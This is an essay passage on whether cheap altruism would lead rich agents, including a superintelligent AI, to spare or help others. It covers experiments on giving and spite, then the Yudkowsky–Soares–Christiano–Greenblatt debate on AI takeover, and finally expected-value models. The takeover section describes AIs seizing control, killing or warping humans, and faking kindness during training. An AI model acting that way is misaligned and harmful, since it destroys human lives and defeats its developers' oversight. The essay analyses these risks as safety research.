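*Individual Preferences for Giving* (Kariv and Markovits, 2005) reports a later experiment that used a graphical version of the game to vary the price in more detail. Participants again ranged from perfectly selfish to wanting the largest total payoff, with others most concerned about whoever had least.

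### Matching grants and larger stakes

Charities lower the price of giving when they find a sponsor to match donations. If the sponsor adds a dollar for each dollar given, a donor can get $1 to the charity for 50 cents, and if the sponsor adds three dollars, for 25 cents. Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested such offers in letters to more than 50,000 previous donors to a nonprofit organisation.

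The offer of a match persuaded more people to give and raised more money per letter, but matching each dollar given with two or three dollars worked no better than matching it with one. Fixed-share spending predicts that donors will give the same amount at each of these ratios. The match may have helped because price mattered up to a point, or because the offer made the appeal more noticeable. Politics also seemed to matter. J-PAL's *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States* reports that the match raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had little effect in other states.

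Some evidence suggests that people are less generous when more money is at stake. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* compares choices about real and imaginary money. Whether the money was real made no significant difference when people had £1 to divide, but they were more selfish with a real £5 than with an imaginary £5. If a few pounds can change how people behave, the shares they give in a laboratory may be a poor guide to what they would do with a fortune.

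*Imagine being a nice guy* reports that even small amounts of real money led to more generous choices and more spiteful ones than imaginary money did, and to fewer equal shares. Experiments with imaginary money may therefore understate both spite and kindness.

### Paying to destroy other people's money

In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) brought 116 people, mostly students, to a laboratory in groups of four. Everyone gambled with money from the experimenters, who also gave extra money to the two people whose surnames came first in the alphabet. These two ended up with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. Each person could then pay to destroy the others' money anonymously. The price was 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session, and nobody could gain money by doing it.

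In Zizzo and Oswald's experiment, 62.5% of people destroyed some of the others' money, and the average person lost almost half of what they had. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25 pence to stop nearly all the destruction, but the price had no detectable effect on how many people destroyed money. It had some effect on how much they destroyed, which averaged £5.64 per person at the three lower prices and £3.15 at 25 pence.

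People destroyed roughly the same amount at 2 pence as at 10 pence. Had they spent a fixed share of their money on harm, they would have destroyed five times as much at the lower price. At the lowest price, it cost 11 pence to destroy £5.64, while at the highest it cost 79 pence to destroy £3.15. People seem to have wanted to do a certain amount of damage and no more, and to have paid whatever it cost within this range. If the desire to harm generally works this way, neither making harm even cheaper nor making it slightly more expensive would much change how much of it people do.

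But the ceiling may have depended on how much the others had. Most people destroyed more of the richest player's money than of anyone else's, and those who hadn't received the extra money were especially likely to target it. Someone who wants to bring undeserving rivals down to their own level will have much more to destroy if the rivals own galaxies.

People may also have destroyed money because they expected to lose their own. In a version of the experiment without that risk (Zizzo, 2003), players destroyed less of others' money and were more sensitive to the price, according to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of experiments on destructive behaviour.

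*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed others' money in about 30% of the cases where they could. They did so in 34% of cases when it was free and 28% when they had to pay, but this difference wasn't significant after accounting for other differences between the studies. In the subset of games similar to Zizzo and Oswald's, people destroyed money less often if they had to pay, but the amount destroyed didn't clearly fall. These results can't show how strongly people respond to a higher price, because the researchers recorded only whether people had to pay, not how much.

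### Secrecy, fear and scarcity

Envy can't easily explain harm between people who have the same amount. Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, gave two players endowments that were equal on average and repeatedly let each destroy the other's money for free. In one version, some money might also disappear by chance, so victims couldn't be sure whether the other player was responsible. Players destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions in this version, compared with 8.5% when victims could tell.

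In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) had people play a similar game only once and made them pay a fifth of the damage they did. Even at that price, people were much more likely to destroy money when they could blame chance (about 26%) than when they couldn't (10%).

But many of these people may have acted out of fear rather than cruelty. Jeon and Mago report that among those who destroyed money in Abbink and Herrmann's game, 56% expected the other player to do the same when the loss could be blamed on chance, and 86% when it couldn't. Experiments in which only one player can do harm remove this fear. In one, nobody attacked when the other player was defenceless, but the rate of destruction was 78% when both players could strike. In another, 4% attacked a defenceless player and about half attacked one who could strike first. In two further experiments with defenceless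 victims, the figures were 11% and 15.5%.

These one-sided experiments come closest to the situation of a galaxy owner whom nobody can attack, and they suggest that most people would leave a defenceless stranger alone.

Scarcity seems to make people more destructive. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) ran a joy-of-destruction game, in which players can pay to destroy another person's money, with livestock herders in southern Namibia. The herders had similar cultures but lived on land of different quality. 40% of those from poor land destroyed the other person's money, compared with 23% of those from better land. Fear of being harmed doesn't fully explain the gap, since the figures were 22% and 7% among herders who didn't expect the other person to harm them.

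If scarcity itself causes this, abundance might make people less spiteful. But the herders on poor land also faced more competition, which could be the cause instead, and galaxy owners could still compete for status or territory.

Vorlaufer (2019), also described by Jeon and Mago, found another effect of being watched in an experiment with 480 people in rural Namibia. About 30% destroyed money when the experimenter could identify them but the other players couldn't, compared with 16% when they had to tell the experimenter their choice in person. Destruction didn't increase when the choice was hidden from the experimenter as well; 19% destroyed money.

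Across all the studies in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, people destroyed money about as often when the victim could observe it (31%) as when nobody could (28%). They did so 14% of the time when other people could observe it, but that figure comes from only four sets of results. Secrecy may therefore matter less in general than Abbink and Sadrieh's game suggests.

In experiments with more than 10,000 people, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues found that people were more willing to harm others at their own expense when they decided as part of a group (*Nastiness in Groups*). Jeon and Mago put the increase at roughly 4% to 13%, and report that it shrank when people had to discuss their reasons or when others could see their choices. Owners who make decisions together might fund more shared goods, but they might also feel less responsible for any harm they do.

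### Giving and harming compared

Andreoni and Miller's experiment allows a rare comparison of giving and harming by the same people. The 34 students in its last session also made choices in which the tokens were already divided and they could only set the value of each token, from nothing to 10 cents. Choosing less than 10 cents left both people with less money.

When the tokens were divided equally, it cost a student $1 to take $1 from the stranger. Two of the 34 students did this, and the average loss across all 34 was about 15 cents. When the same students could give at the same price, they gave an average of $1.35 out of $8. The average gift was therefore about nine times the average loss, well below the 40 to 1 ratio that Brauner and Grosse-Holz guessed. But the average loss depends on two students, so the result could easily have been different.

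Harm was more common when it was cheap and the student was worse off than the stranger. When the stranger had 13 times as many tokens as the student, destroying a dollar of the stranger's money cost the student about 8 cents, and seven students reduced the tokens' value. The stranger lost $1.34 on average, almost exactly what students gave when giving a dollar cost $1. When the student had 13 times as many tokens, only one student reduced the tokens' value. The experiment can't separate the effects of price and envy, because both changed together.

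| | Giving | Harming |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price tested | 25 cents per dollar | Free |
| How many people act | 77% gave something at some price | 0% to 15.5% when the victim was defenceless; 62.5% when both sides could do harm and some had unearned money |
| Effect of a lower price | People gave a larger share of their tokens, but larger matching grants raised no more money | About as many people did harm; the amount changed little below 10 pence per pound |
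| Effect of secrecy | People gave 9% to 15% when even the experimenter couldn't identify them, compared with about 23% otherwise | The rate rose from 10% to 26%, or from 8.5% to almost 40%, when people could blame chance |

The figures for secret giving come from two earlier experiments that Andreoni and Miller cite. Together with the results on harm, they are a reason to worry about owners who live alone in their galaxies, because some of the kindness and some of the restraint that people show in laboratories may depend on somebody knowing about it.

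The way people responded to changes in price is more encouraging. When giving became cheaper, people gave up more of their own money to do it. When harming became cheaper, they mostly did about the same damage and spent less. If both patterns continued at much lower prices, giving would grow faster than harming. However, the two main experiments tested different ranges of prices, which overlap only at a quarter of a dollar or pound. Players who had no reason to fear losing their own money also responded more strongly to the price of harming.

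### From a few dollars to a galaxy

Most of these experiments vary the price of helping or hurting, but abundance mainly changes how rich people are. A galaxy owner who gives away a star has one star fewer, even if they hardly miss it. The price of giving falls only when a unit of resources does more for others than it would for the owner, for example because it can support huge numbers of simulated minds.

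In Andreoni and Miller's formula, increasing the sum has a very different effect from lowering the price of giving. The formula implies that, at a price of $1, students who were mostly but not completely selfish would give about 5% of any sum, however large. At a price of one cent, they would give 99%. Students who mostly wanted equal earnings would give 38% at $1 and 16% at one cent. The one-cent predictions deserve little trust because the lowest price in the experiment was 25 cents, and Andreoni and Miller warn that their approach may work less well outside the range they tested.

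The experiments also can't detect the very weak concern that the cheap altruism argument relies on. With 100 tokens to divide, the smallest whole-token gift is 1%. Someone who would give away only a millionth of a galaxy, or about 100,000 stars, would keep all 100 tokens and look perfectly selfish. The 23% of students who never gave anything may include such people. Likewise, people who never destroyed a stranger's money might still use a millionth of a galaxy for cruelty.

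Experiments with small sums also can't show what happens when selfish wants run out, because winning $10 doesn't satisfy all of anyone's wants. If a galaxy's stars were about as bright as the Sun, its owner would control more than 10²⁴ times as much power as humanity does now. Even large differences between people today cover only a tiny part of that range. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to be generous or cooperative. This is some evidence against the idea that wealth makes people selfish, but we can't infer much from it about people a trillion times richer.

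The direction of people's responses may be more reliable than their size. *Comparing Real and Hypothetical Incentives in Giving and Money Burning Experiments* (Masclet and Rebiere, 2023) tested giving and destroying with both real and imaginary money. The amounts differed between real and imaginary money, but changes in price and starting wealth had similar effects in both.

The recipients in these experiments also differ from the people a galaxy owner might help. A student in a dictator game gives money to someone who already exists and has turned up for the same experiment. The owner might have to create the people who benefit, and could care about existing strangers without wanting to create new people.

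Destroying someone's money is also very different from making them suffer, and people who destroy a few pounds of a stranger's money for amusement might never torture anyone. Some may do it because they are bored or want to affect the outcome. Müller and colleagues (2022) found that people destroyed much less when they had something else to do, and almost nothing when the experimenters described the money as the group's common property.

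However, an anonymous stranger in a laboratory has usually done nothing wrong, so most of these experiments don't test the desire to punish the guilty. Takahashi and Tanaka (2021) came closer to testing it in a large experiment in Japan during the COVID-19 pandemic. People paid to reduce donations to businesses that had stayed open after the government asked them to close. They were no more destructive towards a business when they learned that it was following safety rules or might go bankrupt than they were towards any other.

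## The dispute over whether a powerful AI would spare humanity because it is cheap

The cheap altruism argument has caused more dispute when applied to AI than in any other application. Many AI researchers fear that a powerful AI could seize control of the world and use its resources for goals that nobody intended. Keeping humanity alive might then take less than a billionth of those resources, so even an AI that cared very slightly about people might do it. Experiments on people are a poor guide to how such an AI would behave.

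### Seventy-seven dollars

Some technology enthusiasts think a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would leave Earth alone because the rest of the solar system is so much bigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, so the AI would give up that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault wouldn't send you $77 just because he could easily afford it, and that an AI likewise wouldn't spare Earth just because the sacrifice is small.

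The comparison supports the claim that a low price alone gives nobody a reason to buy something. Arnault would spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted it enough, but his desire for it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would. The claim is clearly right, since a controller with utility ln x + kg gives nothing at any level of wealth if k is zero. It does not settle whether an AI's k would be zero. Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make an AI care about humanity, but he treats that as a separate and longer argument.

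The comparison is also a little unfair, because humans would be asking the AI not to take sunlight they already have, rather than asking for a gift. Many people who give nothing to strangers would still refuse to steal from them.

Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care about humans wouldn't need a large solar system to save them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, or roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But abundance could still matter if the AI cared so little that it gave humans only a trillionth of its energy. If it had only the sunlight that reaches Earth, their share would be about 180 kilowatts, enough to run 1,800 human bodies. If it had the Sun's whole output, each person alive today would get about 50 kilowatts.

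Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that humans could pay for their sunlight by trading with the AI. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and trade cuts the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the example takes both countries' survival as given, and the stronger one might gain more by seizing the other's land. Humans could pay for their sunlight only if they used it to make something the AI valued more than what the AI could make with the same sunlight.

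An easily satisfied AI might leave Earth alone even if it cared about no one, because it would not need the extra energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also thinks an AI with a hundred different wants would probably have at least one that it could always satisfy a little better with more energy.

### Whether the concern would be exactly zero

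Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to humans would take the energy in the Sun and in living things because it could use both. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who had just built one superintelligence and might build a rival. He points out that many horses survived the arrival of the car only because some people like horses. He thinks getting an AI to like humans even a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem", the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

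In the comments on Soares's post, Christiano objected that this leaves out the most important question, which is whether the AI would have even a tiny preference for or against human survival. He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone, so such a preference would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

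Shulman broadly agreed with Christiano. He also doubted that an AI would need to kill people to prevent them from building a rival, since it could assign several superintelligent guards to each person using little more energy than the person's body does. Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for humans, and that he had explained elsewhere why he expected an AI to have none.

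In another exchange with Soares, Christiano explained why he expects an AI to have some concern for humans. By "kindness" he means willingness to help weaker existing beings get what they want. Humans are the only example we have of minds this intelligent, and he thinks they would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources on such kindness. Someone who is 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth is therefore 90% sure that it would be over a million times less kind than humans. Christiano also argues that human preferences are a messy mixture, and that the more varied an AI's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind.

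According to Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness came from many accidents. Our ancestors traded favours, lived near their allies and used empathy to predict what others would do, and an AI would share none of this history. Christiano thinks the number of accidents counts against Yudkowsky, because kindness is less of a fluke if ten different things each made humans a little kinder than if it had a single cause. Other kinds of mind may have their own causes of kindness. AI systems, for example, learn by imitating human writing, and their trainers reward them for treating people well.

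But a system could learn to act kindly in training without caring about anyone. According to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It may act that way for quite different reasons, which would lead it to act differently once it had more options. Christiano also concedes that evolution mostly shaped humans before they were clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent, so kindness would eventually disappear if it were a serious handicap during that training.

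Christiano thinks such arguments could reduce the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat lower, but not to near zero. That seems reasonable, since one example can't support much confidence in either direction.

### Whether slight concern buys a slight share

An AI could care about humans, but not enough to spare them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would kill humans as a by-product, for instance by boiling the oceans. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that sparing them would delay the expansion, probably by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He puts the AI's loss from this delay at well under a billionth of the resources it could ultimately reach.

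But a billionth of Ord's 20 billion accessible galaxies is 20 galaxies. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes compares the AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI that valued 20 galaxies more than humanity would likewise take the galaxies.

Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the whole solar system to avoid killing them. But a billionth of all accessible stars is at least a trillion stars, and even a trillionth is at least a billion. If sparing people caused a delay that lost it that many stars, this AI would kill them all. More abundance would make matters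 worse for humans, because the AI would lose more stars by waiting.

Greenblatt replies that by slight concern he means fixed-share spending, in which the AI would give up a billionth of its resources even after learning how vast they were. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged might have no reason to spare anyone. But he says people don't usually think like that, and even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Another commenter thinks this way of caring is a human quirk that would hold back a more advanced mind.

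The students in Andreoni and Miller's experiment came fairly close to fixed-share spending, but they are weak evidence about AI. An AI might also spare humans because it had something like a rule against killing, which it wouldn't trade off against gaining more stars. Whether it had such a rule would depend on what it learned in training rather than on its wealth.

### Concern of the wrong kind

Soares agrees that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used even a trillionth of its resources to satisfy their preferences in precisely the right way, but he doubts that it would do so in the right way. He says he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them become wiser creatures that understood friendship. He would spend the money on the second option because he likes it better, even though it is only close to what the fish want.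 An AI might do the same with the resources it set aside for humans.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement argues that an AI that had all human values but gave them little weight would eventually spend a small share of the universe on what humans want, while an AI that had only some of those values might spend that share on something terrible. For example, an AI that valued everything humans do except novelty might make people repeat the same wonderful day forever.

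The supplement describes several other forms that slight concern could take:

- The AI grants any wish that fits within a small energy budget, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction.
- It gives people a small world and satisfies their spite and vengefulness as faithfully as their love.
- It makes people live by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all animals equally and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.
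- It copies people's minds into an isolated computer, where the first to master the system rule the others until the stars die.

These are illustrations rather than predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares think it's more likely that the AI wouldn't care at all, and *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of the supplement, calls this one of its central points.

Christiano replies that most people would try something else if they found that the creatures they were trying to help hated the help. They could see that the creatures didn't want to die without a theory of what the creatures would ideally want. Another participant adds that anyone afraid of doing harm could leave the creatures alone.

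This answers the worry about obvious harm well, because people could object and a superintelligence would understand them. It works less well for gradual harm. Soares imagines people who accept each change the AI offers and end up as something they would have hated at the start. The exchange made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would warp people instead of killing them.

The AI's concern for humans might also fade as it reflected on that concern. Oliver Habryka, who joined the debate, compares this to the way many people stopped caring what the gods want once they no longer believed in gods. An AI that now wants to respect "the preferences of existing people" might decide that the idea was confused, or that some improved kind of human deserved its kindness more. Another participant replied that an AI with any kindness would foresee this danger and guide its own thinking to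 stay kind. That requires the AI to notice the problem before its values have changed.

Even people who respect others' wishes won't respect all of them. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines aliens whose morality requires them to turn themselves and their children into paperclips. Many humans would presumably want to stop them by force. An AI might react the same way to something that humans cherish.

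If an AI can pick up slight kindness from human writing, it might also pick up slight cruelty. The supplement points out that an AI that absorbed preferences indiscriminately would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven. Christiano set this possibility aside because he was arguing only against the view that an AI would be indifferent. But someone who would rather die than suffer without end could reasonably prefer an AI with no concern for humans to one with a random mixture of concerns.

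### How many people might die

Greenblatt combines these considerations into a rough estimate of what would happen if a misaligned AI, one that acts against its developers' intentions, took over. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that it would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because others, such as aliens it might later meet, would reward it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI might be too impatient to wait a month or might be racing against other AIs. It might also never get round to such a minor goal, as often happens in human organisations. The chance that the AI has a slight motive and that this is enough is then 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%.

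He also considers other causes of death:

| Cause | Deaths short of certain extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

The first two figures in the middle column include the chance of extinction. Greenblatt puts the overall chance of extinction at about 25%. If humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of deaths is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will in ways they would consider as bad as dying, so the total includes some of the outcomes that Soares fears.

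The result depends heavily on the 85% estimate of the chance that an AI would have at least a slight reason to spare people. One commenter puts that chance at no more than 10–15%. At 15%, the chance that slight concern would both exist and be enough would be only 12%.

Christiano also gives about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions of people, but he worries less about indifference than about AIs at war with each other seizing whatever they needed to win, or a fairly weak AI killing people to force the rest to surrender. In a war, a few days' delay to spare people could lose an AI far more than a billionth of its resources, so the sacrifice would no longer be tiny.

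### What survival on a tiny share would secure

If an AI gave up a billionth of its resources to spare humanity, most of the loss would come from delay, as galaxies moved out of reach. Humanity wouldn't get those galaxies either, and the survivors might keep only Earth, or less. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the planet, and that scanning their brains and running them as software might take only about a trillionth of all resources. An AI that cared very little about humans might choose the option that used the least. Greenblatt counts scanning as death for anyone who, on reflection, wouldn't accept it.

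The AI that values each human life at one unit would also keep people alive without sharing much. In the commenter's example, it gains 10 units if humans use a star and 1,000 if it uses the star itself, so it would never give them a star.

Shulman is more hopeful. He thinks survivors wouldn't have to stay in the solar system or live with primitive technology, because the AI would still give up very little by letting them have more. If it gave them a trillionth of the accessible stars, they would have at least a billion, or one for every eight people alive today. But they would depend on the AI's continued goodwill and would have no say in what happened to the other stars.

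People disagree about how much human survival would matter. Shulman says most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so he thinks it would be misleading to tell them that an AI takeover means almost certain death if it doesn't. Soares cares mostly about the galaxies. He concedes that humanity might have a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo, but says he hasn't thought much about which is likelier because so much more would already have been lost.

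## What follows for the expected value of the future

Survivors who had only an asteroid would have little effect on whether the future was good on balance. Almost all of its happiness and suffering would depend on how much of the galaxies others used for kindness, how much they used for cruelty, and what harm their other uses caused by accident.

### Adding up the good and the harm

Let a be the share of all resources that altruists use to create happiness, and m the share that malicious people use to create suffering. Each unit that altruists use produces e units of happiness, and each unit that malicious people use produces d units of suffering. Every other unit causes s units of suffering as an incidental effect. If a unit of suffering matters w times as much as a unit of happiness, the average value of a unit of resources is

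a·e − w(m·d + (1 − a − m)·s).

Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a is 1%, e and d are 1,000, and s is 1. These efficiencies are illustrative, because nobody knows how much happiness or suffering a unit of resources could produce. If altruists use 40 units for every unit that malicious people use, m is 0.025% and the formula gives 10 − 1.24w, so the future is good if w is below about 8. If the ratio is 10 to 1, m is 0.1% and the formula gives 10 − 1.99w, so the future is good if w is below about 5.

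| Weight on suffering (w) | Value per unit at 40 to 1 | Value per unit at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | −2.4 | −9.9 |

In *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No easy eutopia*, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate that bads such as suffering should get 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods such as happiness, to account for uncertainty about which moral view is right. With a weight of 4, the future in this example is good at either ratio, and with a weight of 10 it is bad at either ratio.

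Most of the suffering in the 40 to 1 case is accidental. Ending all cruelty would raise the break-even weight only from 8 to 10, while making everyone else's projects 90% less harmful would raise it to 29. In the 10 to 1 case, either change would raise it to between 9 and 10. So unless cruel people are fairly common, a little concern for sentient workers could improve the future more than ending all cruelty.

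Efficiency matters too, but only up to a point. If e and d were both 100, the good and the harm would roughly cancel even when suffering and happiness had equal weight. If both were a million, incidental suffering would hardly count, and the break-even weight would be almost 40 in one case and almost 10 in the other. The break-even weight can't exceed the ratio itself unless kindness is more efficient than cruelty. At 10 to 1, someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness can't expect a good future if e and d are equal, however large they are.

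The 1% share is also a guess. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of what they would earn at a real return of 5%. If altruists used 6% of all resources and still outspent malicious people 40 to 1, the break-even weight would be about 25. But philanthropists also pay for opera houses and university buildings, so the share spent on creating as much happiness as possible is probably below 6%.

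### Where the two ratios come from

Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the 40 to 1 ratio to ask whether a civilisation that spread through space would relieve more suffering than it deliberately created, not to estimate the value of the whole future. They assume a 20% chance that, with more knowledge and reflection, we would conclude that the universe is already full of things that matter morally. In that case, they assume altruists would spend a quarter of their resources on relieving whatever suffering they found, which is about 5% in expectation. Malicious people would spend the equivalent of 2.5%, or one fortieth, of the altruists' total resources on creating new suffering. If both are equally efficient, the civilisation relieves twice as much suffering as it deliberately creates. They regard this as an upper bound, since there might not be that much suffering to relieve.

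One critic of the estimate puts the ratio of altruistic to malicious spending at 10 to 1 at most. At that ratio, malicious people would spend 10% as much as altruists, and altruists would spend only about 4.5% of their own total on relief, so the civilisation would create more than twice as much suffering as it relieved. The suffering created and relieved would be equal at a ratio of about 21 to 1. Evidence on how people behave today isn't good enough to show whether the true ratio is above or below that.

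The critic argues for a lower ratio mainly because whoever spreads through space will probably want there to be more life, and may cause a great deal of suffering while sincerely trying to help. That danger is real, but these people aren't malicious, so in the formula their mistakes lower e or raise s rather than raise m. Making all three changes would count the same harm more than once.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate also leaves out new suffering that people cause by accident, which could easily reverse the result. With the illustrative figures above, altruists relieve an average of 0.5 units of suffering for each unit of resources in the universe, while malicious people create 0.25 and everyone else creates 0.99. The civilisation would relieve more suffering than it created only if s were below about 0.25.

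### Suffering that nothing outweighs

As long as w is finite, enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. This leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, that a world with billions of people in torment can be better than one in which everybody flourishes, provided it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Raising w from 1 to 10 doesn't avoid the problem, because ten times as many barely good lives would still be enough.

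Some people conclude that no amount of happiness can outweigh the most extreme suffering. On that view, no ratio of kindness to cruelty is high enough to make the future good. Even at a million to one, malicious people would have a hundred-millionth of all resources, which is a hundred trillion stars if 10²² are within reach.

A long series of pains, each only slightly milder than the last, connects agony to a pinprick. On this view, a barely noticeable reduction somewhere in the series must turn a pain that nothing could outweigh into one that enough pleasure could outweigh. Defenders may find this easier to accept than the Very Repugnant Conclusion, but both sides must accept something counterintuitive.

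Someone who holds the view need not think an empty universe would be best, because they can still compare amounts of suffering. If aliens were already in agony, a civilisation would make things better by rescuing more beings than it tormented. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views on which welfare matters, though not an overwhelming majority, and negative expected value only on views that focus fairly strongly on suffering.

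### If one ruler controls everything

The formula applies to a universe with many owners, where if altruists hold 1% of resources, 1% of the stars support happy people. If a single ruler controls everything, an altruist might get all the stars, but it is much more likely that altruists get none.

If the ruler were a random owner, the expected value would be the same as before. A 1% chance of 1,000 units of happiness is worth 10, just as a guaranteed 1% share is. But rulers aren't random. In an earlier example, altruists outnumbered cruel people by 40 to 1, but a cruel person was ten times as likely as an altruist to become ruler. If there is a 1% chance that the ruler is an altruist, this gives:

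| Ruler | Chance | Value per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 1% | 1,000 |
| Malicious | 0.25% | −1,000w |
| Anyone else | 98.75% | −w |

The sum is 10 − 3.49w, which is positive only when w is below about 2.9. Putting the population's average shares into the formula gave 8 instead, so the average is misleading about what to expect from a dictator.

It's also misleading about a society with many owners, but in the opposite direction, because the majority can outlaw cruelty. If laws stop nine-tenths of it, the break-even weight rises from 8 to almost 10. Someone who thinks a single ruler and a law-governed society are equally likely should average the two results. The sum is then about 10 − 2.25w, which is positive until w reaches about 4.4. Whether the future is good or bad in expectation can therefore depend on how likely a dictatorship is, even if the population's kindness and cruelty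 stay the same.

Even when the expected value of a future under a single ruler is positive, nearly all of the good comes from an outcome with a 1% chance. By far the most likely result is a ruler who is neither kind nor cruel, and a future that is slightly bad.

### Distance from the best

If value is linear in resources, altruists with 1% of them can achieve at most about 1% of what is possible. In the 40 to 1 case, with equal weight on happiness and suffering, the average unit of resources produces 8.76 units of value out of a possible 1,000. That future is clearly good but still falls 99% short of its potential. To be much better, it would need the other owners to create a great deal of happiness without trying to.

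If value levels off as resources grow, much less is lost. Suppose the value of the altruists' work is R/(R + K), where R is the share of all resources they use and K is the share that would take them halfway to the highest possible value, which is 1. If K is a billionth, a 1% share achieves more than 99.9999% of the maximum. If K is 1%, it achieves about half. Having a secure share also matters a great deal on this view. When K is a billionth, a guaranteed 1% of the stars is worth almost a hundred times as much as a 1% chance of controlling all of them.

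MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that, on most plausible moral views, only a narrow range of likely futures achieve most of the possible value unless people deliberately aim for it. They call this claim "no easy eutopia." On a linear view, people would have to use nearly all the accessible resources for something close to the best possible purpose. They expect a few uses to be far better than almost all others. As evidence, they cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. Intensity isn't the same as value, and memories of rare experiences may be unreliable, but the range of minds people could build is also far wider than the range of human brains.

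A ceiling on value doesn't necessarily make a good future easier to reach. If the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, the value of what humanity adds is probably still almost linear. To make a good future easier to reach, the ceiling would have to apply to humanity's own contribution, and even then the result depends heavily on whether good and bad things are counted in one total or two.

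Suppose good and bad things are totalled separately, each with a limit of 1, and the bad is subtracted from the good. If x stars contain good things, their value is x/(x + 1), so a single good star gets halfway to the limit. The same formula gives the harm from stars that contain bad things. A civilisation that made all but one of 10²² stars good would gain almost 1 from the good stars and lose 0.5 from the bad one. With ten bad stars, its total would be about 0.09. Very little good would be lost if altruists had only 1% of the stars, but a cruel owner with a few billion stars would bring the total to about zero. If there were no limit on how bad things could get, the total would fall far below zero.

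If good and bad things are added together before the ceiling applies, a future can be near the best even with a lot of suffering in it. This is the most forgiving view that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider. Strangely, though, if a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled some larger number of happy galaxies, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into one of the best. If there is also no limit on how bad a future can be, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a near-best one, so extinction may be preferable even on this view.

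### Partial agreement and trade

People may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that most people probably won't. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that people who learn them don't want to act on them. If there aren't, people who reflect separately have little reason to reach exactly the same view. Two people could both decide that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best, or which physical structures produce them most efficiently.

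The essay presents partial agreement as more promising. Suppose a minority, perhaps with as little as a millionth of all power, comes to care about whatever is best and trades with everyone else. If most people want a flourishing society in the Milky Way and the minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere, the majority can keep that galaxy and the minority can have the other 20 billion, so both get nearly everything they want. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom could also build one society with plenty of both.

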